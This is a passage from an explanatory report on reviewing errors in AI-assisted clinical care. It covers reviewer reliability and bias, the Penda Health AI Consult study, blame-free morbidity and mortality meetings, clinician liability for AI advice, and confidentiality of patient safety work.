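Earlier experiments also found that reviewers judge the same care more harshly when the outcome is worse. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) paired each of 21 anaesthesia cases with a copy that differed only in whether the injury was mild or severe. Experienced anaesthetists were about 30 per cent more likely to call the care substandard when the injury was severe. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 Dutch supervisors of trainee general practitioners gave the same diagnostic decisions 5.25 out of 10 when the outcome was bad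 and 6.26 when it was good. Marks of 5 or less counted as insufficient, so the outcome could decide whether a trainee passed.

Warning people about outcome bias may not help much. Subjects in Baron and Hershey (1988) said, when asked, that outcomes should not affect how they rated a decision, but outcomes still affected their ratings.

### Overall judgement and written criteria

Most of these reviewers gave an overall judgement of the care. The alternative is to list in advance what good care includes and check whether each item happened, as the QUARITE researchers did in West Africa with their 26 basic criteria. *Validity and reliability of criterion based clinical audit* (Pirkle, Dumont and colleagues, 2012) tested these criteria by having two auditors score the same 185 records from eight hospitals. On a scale where 1 is perfect, reliability was 0.67 in Senegal and 0.84 in Mali, well above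 the figures for preventable deaths.

The scores also had some connection with patient outcomes. Among 633 women in 32 hospitals, those whose records met less than 70 per cent of the criteria had 1.84 times the odds of a stillbirth or early newborn death, after adjustment for differences between hospitals and patients. The confidence interval ran from 1.01 to 3.34, so the true link could be weak.

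Part of the high reliability comes from asking easier questions. Two auditors will rarely disagree about whether a record gives the mother's age or the name of the birth attendant, but neither item proves the care was good. The method also depends on what staff wrote down. Pirkle and colleagues think poorer record-keeping explains the lower figure in Senegal.

A study in nine English hospitals allows a fairer comparison, because its reviewers judged the same 692 sets of notes both overall and against criteria. Reliability was between 0.46 and 0.52 for overall judgements and between 0.61 and 0.88 for criteria, and doctors were the most reliable in both. When a doctor and a nurse each gave an overall judgement of the same record, they agreed poorly or not at all, which suggests that the two professions used different standards.

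Criteria for AI advice could be equally plain. For a refill request, reviewers might check whether the output gave a dose and a frequency, kept both within the range in a named drug reference, accounted for every allergy and interacting drug in the record, and included questions about missing information. The methotrexate advice would fail at least two of these checks, whoever applied them.

The main drawback is the work of writing the list of specific questions and keeping it up to date for each use of each tool. A list also misses whatever its writers did not foresee, which probably includes the strangest AI errors. Reviewers can deal with this by answering the specific questions first and then one open question about anything else that worries them.

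The review form can affect what reviewers conclude. Samost-Williams and colleagues report that a structured format at an American teaching hospital more than doubled the share of complications that surgeons called avoidable. The share that surgeons traced to care after the operation fell from 67 to 28 per cent. A hospital that changes its review form should not compare AI failure rates from before and after the change.

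### How many reviewers a verdict needs

Averaging several independent reviews reduces the noise. If one review has reliability *R*, then *R* is the share of the variation that comes from the cases and 1 − *R* is the share that comes from noise. Averaging *k* reviews divides the noise by *k*, so the reliability of the average is *R* / (*R* + (1 − *R*)/*k*). This simplifies to the Spearman-Brown formula:

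reliability of *k* averaged reviewers = *kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*)

The table applies it to three starting points: 0.25 (typical of the studies of preventable deaths), 0.4 (a middling value), and 0.67 (as in the Senegalese audit).

| Reviewers | *R* = 0.25 | *R* = 0.4 | *R* = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
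| 12 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

Manaseki-Holland and colleagues suggest a reliability of 0.8 for a decision about an individual death, which would take 12 reviewers. At ten minutes each, that is two hours of expert time for one case. With good written criteria, two reviewers could reach the same reliability in a total of 20 minutes. Clear criteria are therefore likely to be a better use of expert time than a large panel, at least for errors that criteria can describe.

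A hospital that only wants to compare groups of cases needs fewer reviews per case, because the noise also averages out across cases. A conference has a harder task because it tries to reach a verdict on one case at a time.

The formula assumes that reviewers make independent mistakes. If all 12 know that the patient died, hindsight bias will push them in the same direction, and their average will be consistent but too harsh. They would also share an error if they had all learned from an outdated guideline.

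### Why discussion can produce consensus without accuracy

Conference participants usually deal with disagreement by talking about it. In an American experiment, 13 doctors reviewed the records of 95 patients with serious complications, such as kidney failure. They rated each record alone, discussed it with a partner and then rated it again. The researchers measured agreement within pairs and between doctors who had taken part in different discussions.

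| Question | Within pairs: before, after | Across pairs: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Did medical care cause the complication? | 0.46, 0.71 | 0.36, 0.40 |
| How good was the care overall? | 0.35, 0.58 | 0.14, 0.17 |

Discussing a record made partners agree much more with each other, but hardly more with reviewers in other pairs. If discussion had led them to the right answer, agreement between pairs should have risen too. More likely, one partner persuaded the other, and a different pair would have settled on a different verdict. Partners agreed more with each other than with outsiders even before they discussed a record, presumably because they had picked up each other's habits from earlier cases.

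When everyone at a conference agrees, they may only have adopted the opinion of its most persuasive member. The two clinicians who classified Mui and colleagues' constructed cases agreed perfectly, but that agreement also needs to be treated with caution because both had helped design the classification scheme.

Discussion is still useful for pointing out facts that someone overlooked, so members can submit written ratings before the meeting and change them during it. The chair can record the original ratings and any changes, with the reasons. A change made because someone found an allergy in the notes is more convincing than one made because the senior consultant disagreed. Independent ratings take more preparation than the usual arrangement, in which one person prepares the case and presents it to the others. If three reviewers each spent ten minutes on a case, 20 cases would take ten hours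 of their combined time before the meeting. Discussing only the cases on which the ratings differed could recover some of that time.

### Grading AI-assisted care in Kenya

The largest test of AI advice in these terms comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's work during the visit. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red warning before continuing. Penda randomly gave the tool to about half its clinicians, and the study covered 39,849 visits.

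A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them Kenyan, then graded 5,666 of the visits without knowing that an AI tool was involved. In the main study period, they found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, but it could not easily have influenced reviewers who did not know about the tool.

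Two doctors graded each of 1,387 visits, and they often disagreed. Kappa for whether there was an error ranged from 0.22 for treatment to 0.29 for tests. The doctors faulted the treatment in roughly half of all visits, so a kappa of 0.22 means that two of them agreed on whether it was wrong about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They disagreed this much despite training by video call, regular question sessions and worked examples of each grade, so training and examples evidently don't remove disagreement when the question is as broad as whether a management plan is good.

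The comparison between the groups can still be sound. Neither group's reviewers had reason to be harsher than the other's, and averaging thousands of ratings removes much of the noise. Random mistakes by reviewers would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one. But for any single visit, one doctor's verdict was a poor predictor of another's.

The researchers also had two newer OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, grade the visits. The models agreed with the doctors more than the doctors agreed with each other. On errors in taking the patient's history, for example, kappa was 0.28 and 0.31 between a model and a doctor, and 0.26 between two doctors.

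A grader who is merely consistent will agree with each of several erratic graders more than they agree with one another, so this result does not show that the models were better judges. If one doctor's ratings have reliability *R*, a system that always gave the average rating of all such doctors would have a correlation of only √*R* with any one of them, or 0.63 when *R* is 0.4. How often an AI disagrees with a single expert is therefore a poor estimate of how often the AI is wrong.

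With AI Consult, treatment errors were 19 to 22 per cent lower according to the models' grades and 13 per cent lower according to the doctors'. The models' grades may have captured real improvements that noise in the doctors' grades obscured. They may also have been biased towards notes written with help from a related model, which would exaggerate the benefit.

These graders judged the clinicians' care rather than the AI's advice. Penda had judged the advice in an internal audit of 100 random cases from an earlier version of the tool. Its quality team scored 64 answers as outstanding, 21 as good and 14 as neutral, could not assess one, and found none unsafe. By the rule of three, up to about 3 per cent of answers could still have been unsafe. The team also knew it was grading its own organisation's tool, and Korom and colleagues give no agreement rate for the audit.

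Doctors found a meaningful diagnostic error in 46 per cent of visits where the tool's last warning about the diagnosis was red, 35 per cent where it was yellow and 21 per cent where it was green. The tool's warnings thus tended to match the doctors' findings, but they differed in more than half of the red visits and about a fifth of the green ones. For tests, the colour made no difference to how often doctors found errors. Either the tool or the doctors could have been right where they differed, and more grading by similar doctors would not settle these cases.

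### When the AI makes fewer mistakes than its reviewers

A panel of experts is a sensible standard as long as the experts know better than the system they judge. Korom and colleagues, citing several earlier studies, write that the best language models now often outperform doctors on benchmarks (standard sets of test cases), but that these gains had not yet brought measurable benefits in live care. Still, some hospitals will be reviewing tools that make fewer mistakes on a given task than the reviewers.

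Suppose such a tool makes 20 errors in 1,000 outputs. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the errors but wrongly faults 10 per cent of the correct outputs will flag 16 errors and 98 correct outputs. Only 14 per cent of the 114 flags are then actual errors. The table shows the same reviewer's results for tools with lower and higher error rates.

| Errors in 1,000 outputs | Errors flagged | Correct outputs flagged | Share of flags that are errors |
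|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 5 | 4 | about 100 | 4% |

A reviewer who is right in most disagreements with a poor tool will be wrong in most disagreements with a good one, even if the reviewer's skill hasn't changed. If a conference reviewing a good tool treated each flagged disagreement as a failure, it would spend most of its time correcting advice that was already right, and might make the tool worse.

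Expert review also becomes less able to measure progress. If the tool improved from 20 errors to five, the reviewer's flags would fall from 114 to about 104, a difference that chance could easily produce. In principle the hospital can correct for false alarms:

true error rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (0.114 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 2 per cent. If the hospital believed the false-alarm rate was 9 per cent, it would get 3.4 per cent, and if it believed the rate was 11 per cent, it would get 0.6 per cent. To estimate the false-alarm rate to within one percentage point, it would need to test its reviewers on about 3,500 outputs already known to be correct.

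Doctronic's figures from Utah have the same ambiguity. Its doctors did not agree with 9 per cent of the renewals the AI recommended. Those cases could be mostly AI errors or mostly false alarms, and the doctors could also have missed errors among the renewals they accepted.

A second opinion makes the flags more reliable. If another equally skilled reviewer independently checked the 114 flagged outputs, about 13 errors and 10 correct outputs would still be flagged, so 57 per cent of the remaining flags would be right. This would require 114 more reviews and would lose three real errors that the first reviewer had caught. The gain would be smaller if the two reviewers shared misconceptions.

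Experts are still useful despite these numbers. A reviewer doesn't have to be a better diagnostician than the AI to notice that it ignored an allergy, got a sum wrong or recommended a dose outside the range in a reference book. Reviewers may also have information that the tool lacked, such as what the patient said on the telephone. False alarms should be much rarer for errors like these, because the reviewer can point to evidence. The 10 per cent figure is more plausible for matters of judgement, such as whether to order a scan, where a reviewer's only evidence may be that they would have done something different.

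Before recording an error, a review group could therefore ask for evidence beyond the reviewer's opinion, such as a guideline, a fact in the record or a later test result. This takes time and will leave out some errors that an experienced doctor senses but can't document. The group could keep those cases on a separate list and look for a pattern.

### Hiding the outcome and the source of the advice

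The most direct remedy for hindsight bias is to keep the outcome from reviewers until they have given a verdict. Someone outside the panel has to prepare a file that stops at the moment of the decision, which can be awkward when later notes refer back to that decision. Reviewers will also guess that something went wrong if every case comes from the list of harmed patients, so the review has to include some cases that turned out well. After the verdicts, the chair can reveal the outcomes, which the group needs to decide how urgently to act.

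Reviewers may also be harsher, or more trusting, when they know that advice came from a machine. The hospital could hide the source by showing them an AI's recommendation and a clinician's for the same patient, without labels. This also provides a baseline for the AI's score. If reviewers fault 12 per cent of the AI's recommendations and 15 per cent of the clinicians', the AI's rate is no reason to withdraw the tool.

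Penda's software had a "shadow mode" that would make such comparisons easier. In this mode, the tool analysed visits and stored its responses without showing them to the clinician, so reviewers could compare the AI's advice with a decision it had not influenced. To do this with a tool already in use, a hospital would have to switch off the display for some clinicians, withholding advice that might have helped.

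AI systems often write in a recognisable style, so removing the labels may not hide which recommendation came from the AI. An editor can put both recommendations into the same format, but this may remove a fault, such as a dangerous ambiguity in the original advice. Blind review is therefore best suited to judging the medical content. Reviewers need the original screen to judge how the advice came across, and the full record to work out where the risk arose.

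### Later outcomes and uncertain verdicts

Later events sometimes show who was right. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a thyroid scan that an AI tool classifies as probable cancer and a specialist reads as a harmless cyst. A biopsy could show within days that the AI was wrong, but if the specialist overrides the tool and orders no biopsy, it may take years to find out who was right. A hospital that counted only cases with test results would therefore see more of the tool's false alarms than of its correct warnings that doctors ignored.

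Follow-up also takes time and misses many patients. Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visit and got answers for 39 per cent of visits. Of those who answered, 3.8 per cent of the group with AI Consult were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so this comparison was a weak test of whether the advice was right.

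Using later outcomes to judge the AI conflicts somewhat with hiding them from reviewers. A biopsy can show whether a nodule was cancer, but not whether a recommendation was reasonable given what the scan showed. If a tool estimates a 20 per cent risk of cancer and the patient turns out to have it, the estimate may still have been accurate. The hospital can check such estimates only by comparing predicted risks with actual cancer rates across many patients.

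When neither criteria nor outcomes can settle a case, the panel should be able to say so. In the studies that Manaseki-Holland and colleagues analysed, reviewers chose "uncertain" in 14 per cent of British reviews and 17 per cent of American ones. Without that option, they would have had to guess, and a model later trained on those guesses would learn some wrong answers.

Uncertain verdicts turn the error rate into a range. If a panel reviews 100 random outputs and finds four errors, 90 correct answers and six uncertain cases, it can say only that between 4 and 10 per cent of the sample was wrong. Busy or timid reviewers may also call a case uncertain to avoid an argument. Requiring them to write down what information would settle the case can help prevent this. If the possible harm is serious, they can order a precaution in the meantime, such as a pharmacist's check.

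### Reviewers who use AI themselves

Reviewers with a long record to read may well ask an AI system to summarise it or suggest a verdict. This exposes them to the same automation bias as the clinicians whose cases they review. Toro-Tobon argues that clinicians already short of time and attention cannot reliably detect and correct the errors of complex AI systems. A reviewer has more time than a doctor in a clinic, but may be just as inclined to accept a fluent explanation.

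An AI assistant could also make a panel look more reliable than it is. If three reviewers each read the same AI summary, they will tend to miss whatever it left out, and their agreement will rise for the same reason it rose between partners in the American experiment. The Spearman-Brown formula would then overstate the reliability of their average, because their mistakes would no longer be independent.

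Incentives can add to the pressure. Penda told each clinician how often they left a red warning unresolved and how they ranked against colleagues, and the share of visits that ended in red fell from 35–40 per cent to 20 per cent. Korom and colleagues had checked the red warnings and found most of them good, so the fall was probably an improvement. But the measure also counts a correct rejection of a warning as a failure to act. Reviewers who earned credit for agreeing with an AI assistant would have a reason to stop looking for its mistakes.

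Mui and colleagues would allow AI to help code large numbers of cases and find patterns, but want the human panel to make the final classification. That safeguard works only if the panel sometimes overrules the AI. Reviewers can record their own verdict before they see the AI's, and the main drawback is losing the time that a ready-made verdict would have saved. The hospital can also plant mistakes, such as a missing allergy, in some of the AI's summaries. If reviewers overlooked eight of 20 planted mistakes, the hospital would know that they were relying on the summaries too much. Someone would have to correct the planted mistakes before the summaries reached the official record.

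## Running the meeting without blame

In the methotrexate case, a complete log would show what the AI system recommended, but only the doctor knows how carefully they read it. A doctor who signed the refill without reading it at the end of a long clinic is unlikely to admit this to colleagues if they expect a reprimand. How the chair runs the meeting therefore affects how much the reviewers find out.

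### The chair and the order of speaking

Safer Care Victoria, an Australian state agency, makes the chair responsible for most of this in its guide *A systems-focused framework for Morbidity and Mortality meetings* (2024). The chair sets the agenda, makes sure the right people can come, sums up the findings and follows up unfinished actions. At the start, the chair reminds everyone of the rules of conduct and asks them not to identify patients or staff. The chair should stop any discussion of whose fault the event was. The agency also wants leaders to admit their own mistakes and doubts, which makes it easier for others to do the same.

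An AI case needs a more independent chair than most surgical cases. The head of department may have chosen the tool or promised managers that it would save money, which would give them a motive to conclude that the doctor should have checked more carefully. Mui and colleagues' rule that reviewers be independent of the hospital's dealings with vendors makes sense for the chair too.

Under the Victorian framework, meetings begin with unfinished actions from earlier meetings. Before the meeting, the presenter of each case talks to the staff involved, who know that their case is coming up and can choose whether to attend. The group therefore hears the staff's account even if they stay away.

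Safer Care Victoria did not design this for AI, but a hospital could adapt it. A 30-minute slot for the methotrexate case might look like this:

| Minutes | Who speaks | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Presenter | What the tool received and displayed, and what people did |
| 5 | Clinic staff and pharmacist, most junior first | Missing facts, and how refills normally work |
| 3 | Vendor's engineer, who then leaves | Answers to questions of fact |
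| 7 | Whole group | Causes |
| 7 | Whole group | Actions, each with an owner and a date |
| 3 | Chair | What the patient will hear, and from whom |

Junior staff go first because few of them will contradict a consultant who has just given an opinion. Actions need their own time because the group can easily spend the whole discussion on a puzzling model. A group that spent 25 minutes on why the model relied on the pill bottle would have little time left to arrange a pharmacist's check.

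The vendor's engineer may be the only person who knows how the tool handles a missing frequency, so excluding the vendor could leave the group without that information. But the vendor has a commercial interest in the verdict, and clinicians may speak less freely in front of a company that could later dispute liability with them. Sending the vendor written questions before the meeting would shorten its time there or make its attendance unnecessary.

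Inviting patients poses a similar problem. The woman with arthritis could tell the group how often she actually took her tablets, which no record shows. But her presence might make staff more guarded, and the discussion might distress her. A member of the group could instead interview her beforehand, then read out her account and any questions she wants answered.

### A presentation template in Michigan

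A fixed format helps the chair because every presenter has to cover causes and actions, however embarrassing the case. Dermody, Thorne and Morrison (2025), in *Improving the quality of surgical morbidity and mortality conference*, tested one in a University of Michigan ear, nose and throat department. The format has eight slides, which include the reason for choosing the case, a one-slide history, contributing factors, apparent causes, relevant research and suggested actions. The presenter, usually the trainee most closely involved, has ten minutes, and a moderator then leads five minutes of discussion.

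Attendees rated the presentations at three monthly conferences before the change and three after it. The effect size in the table is the difference between the two average ratings divided by the typical spread of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| What attendees rated | Before | After | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for choosing the case | 3.55 | 3.92 | 0.64 |
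| Contributing factors | 3.56 | 3.90 | 0.53 |
| Expected benefit to patients | 2.88 | 3.78 | 0.53 |
| Understanding of the event | 3.35 | 3.61 | 0.35 |
| Corrective actions | 3.61 | 3.80 | 0.27 |
| Overall quality | 4.50 | 4.72 | 0.33 |

The template seems to have made the cases clearer, but it helped least with corrective actions, which matter most to the next patient. The results are opinions from people who knew the format had changed, and there was no control group. The department received 127 responses before the change and 61 after. If the less enthusiastic attendees stopped responding, the averages would have risen without any improvement in the presentations.

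The large rise in expected benefit to patients is also odd. Answers about patient benefit would have to be about three times as spread out as answers about case selection for a 0.9-point rise to give an effect size of only 0.53. One of the figures may be a misprint.

One of the department's cases is more persuasive than the ratings. Surgeons ordered drugs straight after operations to prevent blood clots, but the orders vanished from the electronic record when the patient moved to a ward. Residents had known about this for years and had worked around it. After the conference discussed a patient who had gone without the drugs, the hospital changed the record system within two weeks.

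Clinicians could easily treat an AI system's faults the same way. Those who had learned that a tool overlooks missing frequencies would check each one by hand, but a new colleague wouldn't know to. Reviewers need to hear about these workarounds, but clinicians who describe one may have to admit that they broke a rule or tolerated a known danger.

### How blame suppresses candour

Charles Bosk spent 18 months observing surgeons at an American teaching hospital for *Forgive and Remember*. Senior surgeons forgave errors of technique and judgement as long as juniors admitted them and learned from them. They were much harsher about what Bosk called normative errors, such as hiding a complication from a superior, because these made a junior seem untrustworthy. This gave juniors a strong reason to be honest with their seniors.

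Bosk also described quasi-normative errors, in which a junior got in trouble for ignoring a senior surgeon's personal preferences, even if other surgeons would have approved. AI tools could cause many such disputes. A department head who distrusts the tool may see following its advice as laziness, while one who championed it may see overriding it as arrogance. The chair can ask whether the hospital had any written rule before the group treats either choice as a lapse.

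The management researcher Amy Edmondson found stronger evidence that fear hides errors. In her study of eight hospital units, published in 1996, units whose nurses thought well of their manager and teamwork had higher recorded rates of medication errors, the opposite of what she had expected. A second researcher, who did not know those rates, then observed the units and interviewed staff. The units he found most open about mistakes tended to have the most recorded errors.

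Edmondson concluded that the better-led units were probably reporting more of their errors rather than making more. Eight units is a small sample, and nobody knew how many errors had occurred, so other explanations are possible. But the study is a good reason not to rank departments by the number of AI errors they report, because managers might criticise the most honest ones.

Many staff still expect to be punished for errors. In the 2018 results of a US government survey of more than 600 hospitals, only 47 per cent of answers about punitive responses to error were favourable, the lowest score for any topic. In England's 2023 National Health Service staff survey, about six in ten respondents agreed that their organisation treated people involved in errors fairly, and some of the rest were neutral. The two surveys' questions differ too much to compare the countries.

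Formal reporting arrangements don't guarantee support for staff. *Prevalence of adverse events and their manifestations in health professionals* reports a survey of 419 staff at a Colombian hospital. In the survey, 84 per cent said there was an anonymous reporting system and 89 per cent said the hospital analysed the causes of adverse events, but only 31 per cent said that staff involved in such an event could get psychological help if they wanted it.

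AI could make people either more or less candid. Doctors may find it easier to report a machine's mistake than their own. But they may describe the tool's fault in detail and leave out that they had stopped reading its recommendations weeks earlier. A doctor who pasted a patient's details into an unapproved chatbot has even more reason to keep quiet.

### Just culture and its critics

Most hospitals aim for a just culture, a policy of learning from honest errors and disciplining only reckless or deliberate conduct. In the version that the American safety consultant David Marx popularised in 2001, managers console someone who made a simple error, coach someone who drifted into a risky habit, and discipline someone who knowingly took an unjustifiable risk.

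With the methotrexate refill, misreading "daily" as "weekly" would be a simple error. Approving refills without reading them, because the last 500 were fine, would be a risky habit. Continuing to use the tool after the hospital had withdrawn it as dangerous would probably be reckless.

The risky habit is the hardest of these to judge fairly. Automation bias is common, and a clinic that allows 20 seconds for each refill almost guarantees it. James Reason recommended asking whether a similarly qualified colleague would have done the same in those circumstances. If most doctors in that clinic would have approved the refill, coaching one of them won't protect the next patient.

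Safer Care Victoria keeps reckless behaviour, suspected deliberate harm and individual performance problems out of the meeting. If evidence of any of these emerges in a discussion, the chair should presumably stop and refer the case elsewhere. Staff need to know about this limit in advance. Otherwise they may take "blameless" to mean that nothing they describe can lead to discipline, and feel tricked if something does.

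The safety researcher Sidney Dekker criticizes just culture on the grounds that its line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct depends on who draws it, and that managers usually do. He prefers a restorative approach, which starts with three questions: who was hurt, what do they need, and who is obliged to provide it? His concern applies strongly to AI, because the managers who decide whether a doctor was reckless may also have bought the tool and set the doctor's workload.

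The American patient safety experts Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost argued in 2009 that hospitals had become too reluctant to penalise doctors who repeatedly ignored sound safety rules, such as washing their hands. But they wanted penalties only where the rule clearly worked, staff knew about it and the hospital had made it easy to follow. A rule that doctors must verify every AI output would often fail the last condition, but a rule against entering patients' details into unapproved chatbots could meet it if the hospital provided an approved alternative.

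### Clinicians as liability sinks

A hospital can promise not to punish a doctor, but it can't promise that courts or licensing boards won't. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* warns that people often confuse four kinds of accountability: legal liability, the clinician's duty to review outputs, the hospital's duty to oversee its tools, and the vendor's duties regarding accuracy and updates. A review meeting can examine how well the clinicians, hospital and vendor did their jobs without deciding who should pay compensation.

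Tom Lawton, a British intensive care doctor, and several colleagues warned in 2024 that clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for AI. A heat sink draws heat away from a machine's other parts. Similarly, a doctor who approves an AI system's recommendation may draw legal liability away from the companies that designed and sold the system, even if the doctor cannot know how it reached its answer.

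Toro-Tobon argues in the *BMJ* against relying on a "clinician in the loop". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs, but Toro-Tobon believes this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

In the thyroid example, accepting the AI's warning of cancer could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. But a doctor who overrides it has to document the decision, reassure the patient and explain why there will be no biopsy, and may be liable for the delay if the AI was right. Doctors therefore have reasons to accept the warning that have little to do with whether it is correct.

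This is a good argument against making the doctor the only safeguard, but a weaker one against having doctors review outputs at all, since they may have information the tool lacks. A review group can find out whether the safeguard was realistic. If doctors in the methotrexate clinic had no time to check old records, the group should record that the hospital was relying on a check that nobody could perform.

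Doctors do not generally want to give up responsibility. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, patients wanted an identifiable doctor to answer for every decision, and the doctors agreed that responsibility stayed with them. But they pointed out that they had no control over how the systems worked. One doctor wanted developers to share responsibility but thought it unlikely.

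Surveys show no consensus on how to divide responsibility. Among the junior doctors in *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, 38 per cent held the clinician solely responsible for harm involving AI, and the rest divided responsibility among clinicians, hospitals and developers. In *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a Romanian survey that allowed several answers, 77.4 per cent of respondents held the clinician responsible for a wrong AI-assisted diagnosis, 49.5 per cent the developer and 28.3 per cent the institution.

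### How the public and mock jurors assign responsibility

*Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with fictional cases. In the first, participants read about harm to a patient that involved a doctor, an AI system or both. They held the hospital more responsible when AI was involved, and said they would be more likely to complain or sue.

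Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes the second experiment, which varied how the doctor and the AI worked together. In one version, the AI did most of the work under limited supervision. In another, the doctor reviewed the AI's answer. In the third, the doctor made an independent assessment and combined it with the AI's. Participants held the hospital less responsible in the third version and were less inclined to complain.

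Neither result predicts how many patients would actually sue. *Patient-reported harm from NHS treatment or care* found that of 988 people who said that British health care had harmed them, 17.0 per cent made a formal complaint and 2.1 per cent made a legal claim. Participants who rated the hospital as less responsible may also have blamed the doctor instead.

Cambridge Judge Business School suggests that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. That is reasonable if doctors form their own opinions. If they mostly click "approve", the description would mislead patients and make the doctors look more responsible than they were. Case review can help a hospital find out which of these its doctors are doing.

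Studies of mock jurors suggest that disagreeing with a correct AI is legally risky. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 participants considered a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, concluded that missing something the AI had found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

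How the radiologist works with the AI also matters. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse. Mock jurors sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had done a double read with AI assistance rather than a single read.

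*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* used a fictional ovarian cancer patient harmed by her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either a standard or an unusual dose, and the doctor either accepted or rejected its advice. As the title indicates, following the advice can reduce a doctor's liability.

These findings could undermine case review. An override leaves a record that the doctor saw the AI's advice and rejected it, which would help the patient's lawyer if the AI was right. Doctors who know this may accept advice they doubt. A hospital that uses overrides to flag cases for review would then find fewer errors, even though more were reaching patients.

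### The dispute over a liability shield

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, wants the law to spread liability more widely, and its October 2026 framework divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems. The AMA reasons that much of AI development and deployment is outside doctors' control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The framework also targets indemnification clauses, which vendors can use to make customers cover the cost of claims (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

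In November the AMA went further and called for state and federal laws to protect doctors from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations. Under its proposal, hospitals, insurers and other organisations that require doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for harm from its errors.

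The case for a legal shield is strongest when the doctor could not have detected the error. An AI system might sort patients by urgency before any doctor sees them, or base a plausible recommendation on incomplete laboratory results. Doctors can't check information they have no access to, even under threat of a lawsuit.

One drawback of shielding doctors from lawsuits is that they may check less carefully and miss errors they could have caught. A shield could also leave patients with nobody to sue. Bettelheim describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death that involved software for detecting heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable, because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. If other courts ruled the same way and the law also protected the doctor, the patient's family might get nothing unless the law made developers liable.

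The phrase "as intended" could also remove much of the shield's value. A vendor can instruct doctors to verify every output against the full medical record. A doctor who accepted the methotrexate refill without that check would then have used the tool incorrectly and lost the protection.

Other organisations disagree with the AMA or have different priorities. According to Law360, the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license American doctors, published principles that the AMA read as making doctors solely liable. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard health law professor, was surprised by the emphasis on doctors and thought hospitals that bought or introduced AI badly should bear some liability.

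Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how well the systems they supply work. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes extra monitoring after a product goes on sale if the burden doesn't depend on the product's risk. Both would thus like others to carry more of the burden, which is a good reason not to draw all of a review group's members from one organisation.

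### What the law keeps confidential

People speak more freely at a meeting if a lawyer can't later read out what they said. In the United States, most states protect some kinds of peer review, and the federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects "patient safety work product". This is mainly information that a hospital assembles to report to a patient safety organisation, a government-listed body that collects and analyses such reports. It also includes the hospital's deliberations within that process.

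Courts and disciplinary bodies generally can't obtain or use this material, with narrow exceptions, such as for some criminal cases. The law also forbids hospitals to punish staff for reporting in good faith. It does not protect the underlying medical record, or information that the hospital collects for other purposes. In an AI case, the division would probably look like this:

| Probably protected | Probably not protected |
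|---|---|
| The group's discussion and individual ratings | The patient's record and prescription |
| An analysis prepared for the patient safety organisation | Routine logs of the AI's inputs and outputs |
| The report to that organisation | A separate report that state law requires |

Hospitals can't make an existing record confidential by sending a copy to a patient safety organisation. Florida's supreme court also ruled in 2017 that federal patient safety law did not let a hospital withhold adverse incident reports that the state constitution entitled patients to see.

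The law complicates inviting the vendor. A hospital may share protected material in some cases, for example if every health professional or organisation identified in it consents, or if identifying details are removed. Another exception allows sharing with companies that must report to the FDA about a regulated product, but the FDA regulates only software that counts as a medical device, so this exception won't cover every AI tool. It would often be simplest to send the vendor the technical facts from ordinary logs and keep the discussion of staff conduct private.

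Since 2023, England's national investigator, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, has examined serious risks without assigning blame. The law protects what witnesses tell it unless the High Court orders disclosure, but an ordinary hospital conference has no equivalent protection. English hospitals also have a legal duty of candour, which requires them to tell patients about incidents that cause significant harm, apologise, and write to them with the results of further enquiries.

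### Telling the patient

The hospital can tell a patient what happened without sharing a transcript of the meeting. It can explain that it used an AI system, what went wrong, what it still doesn't know and what it will change. The explanation should come from someone who can answer questions, and the patient should know whom to contact later.

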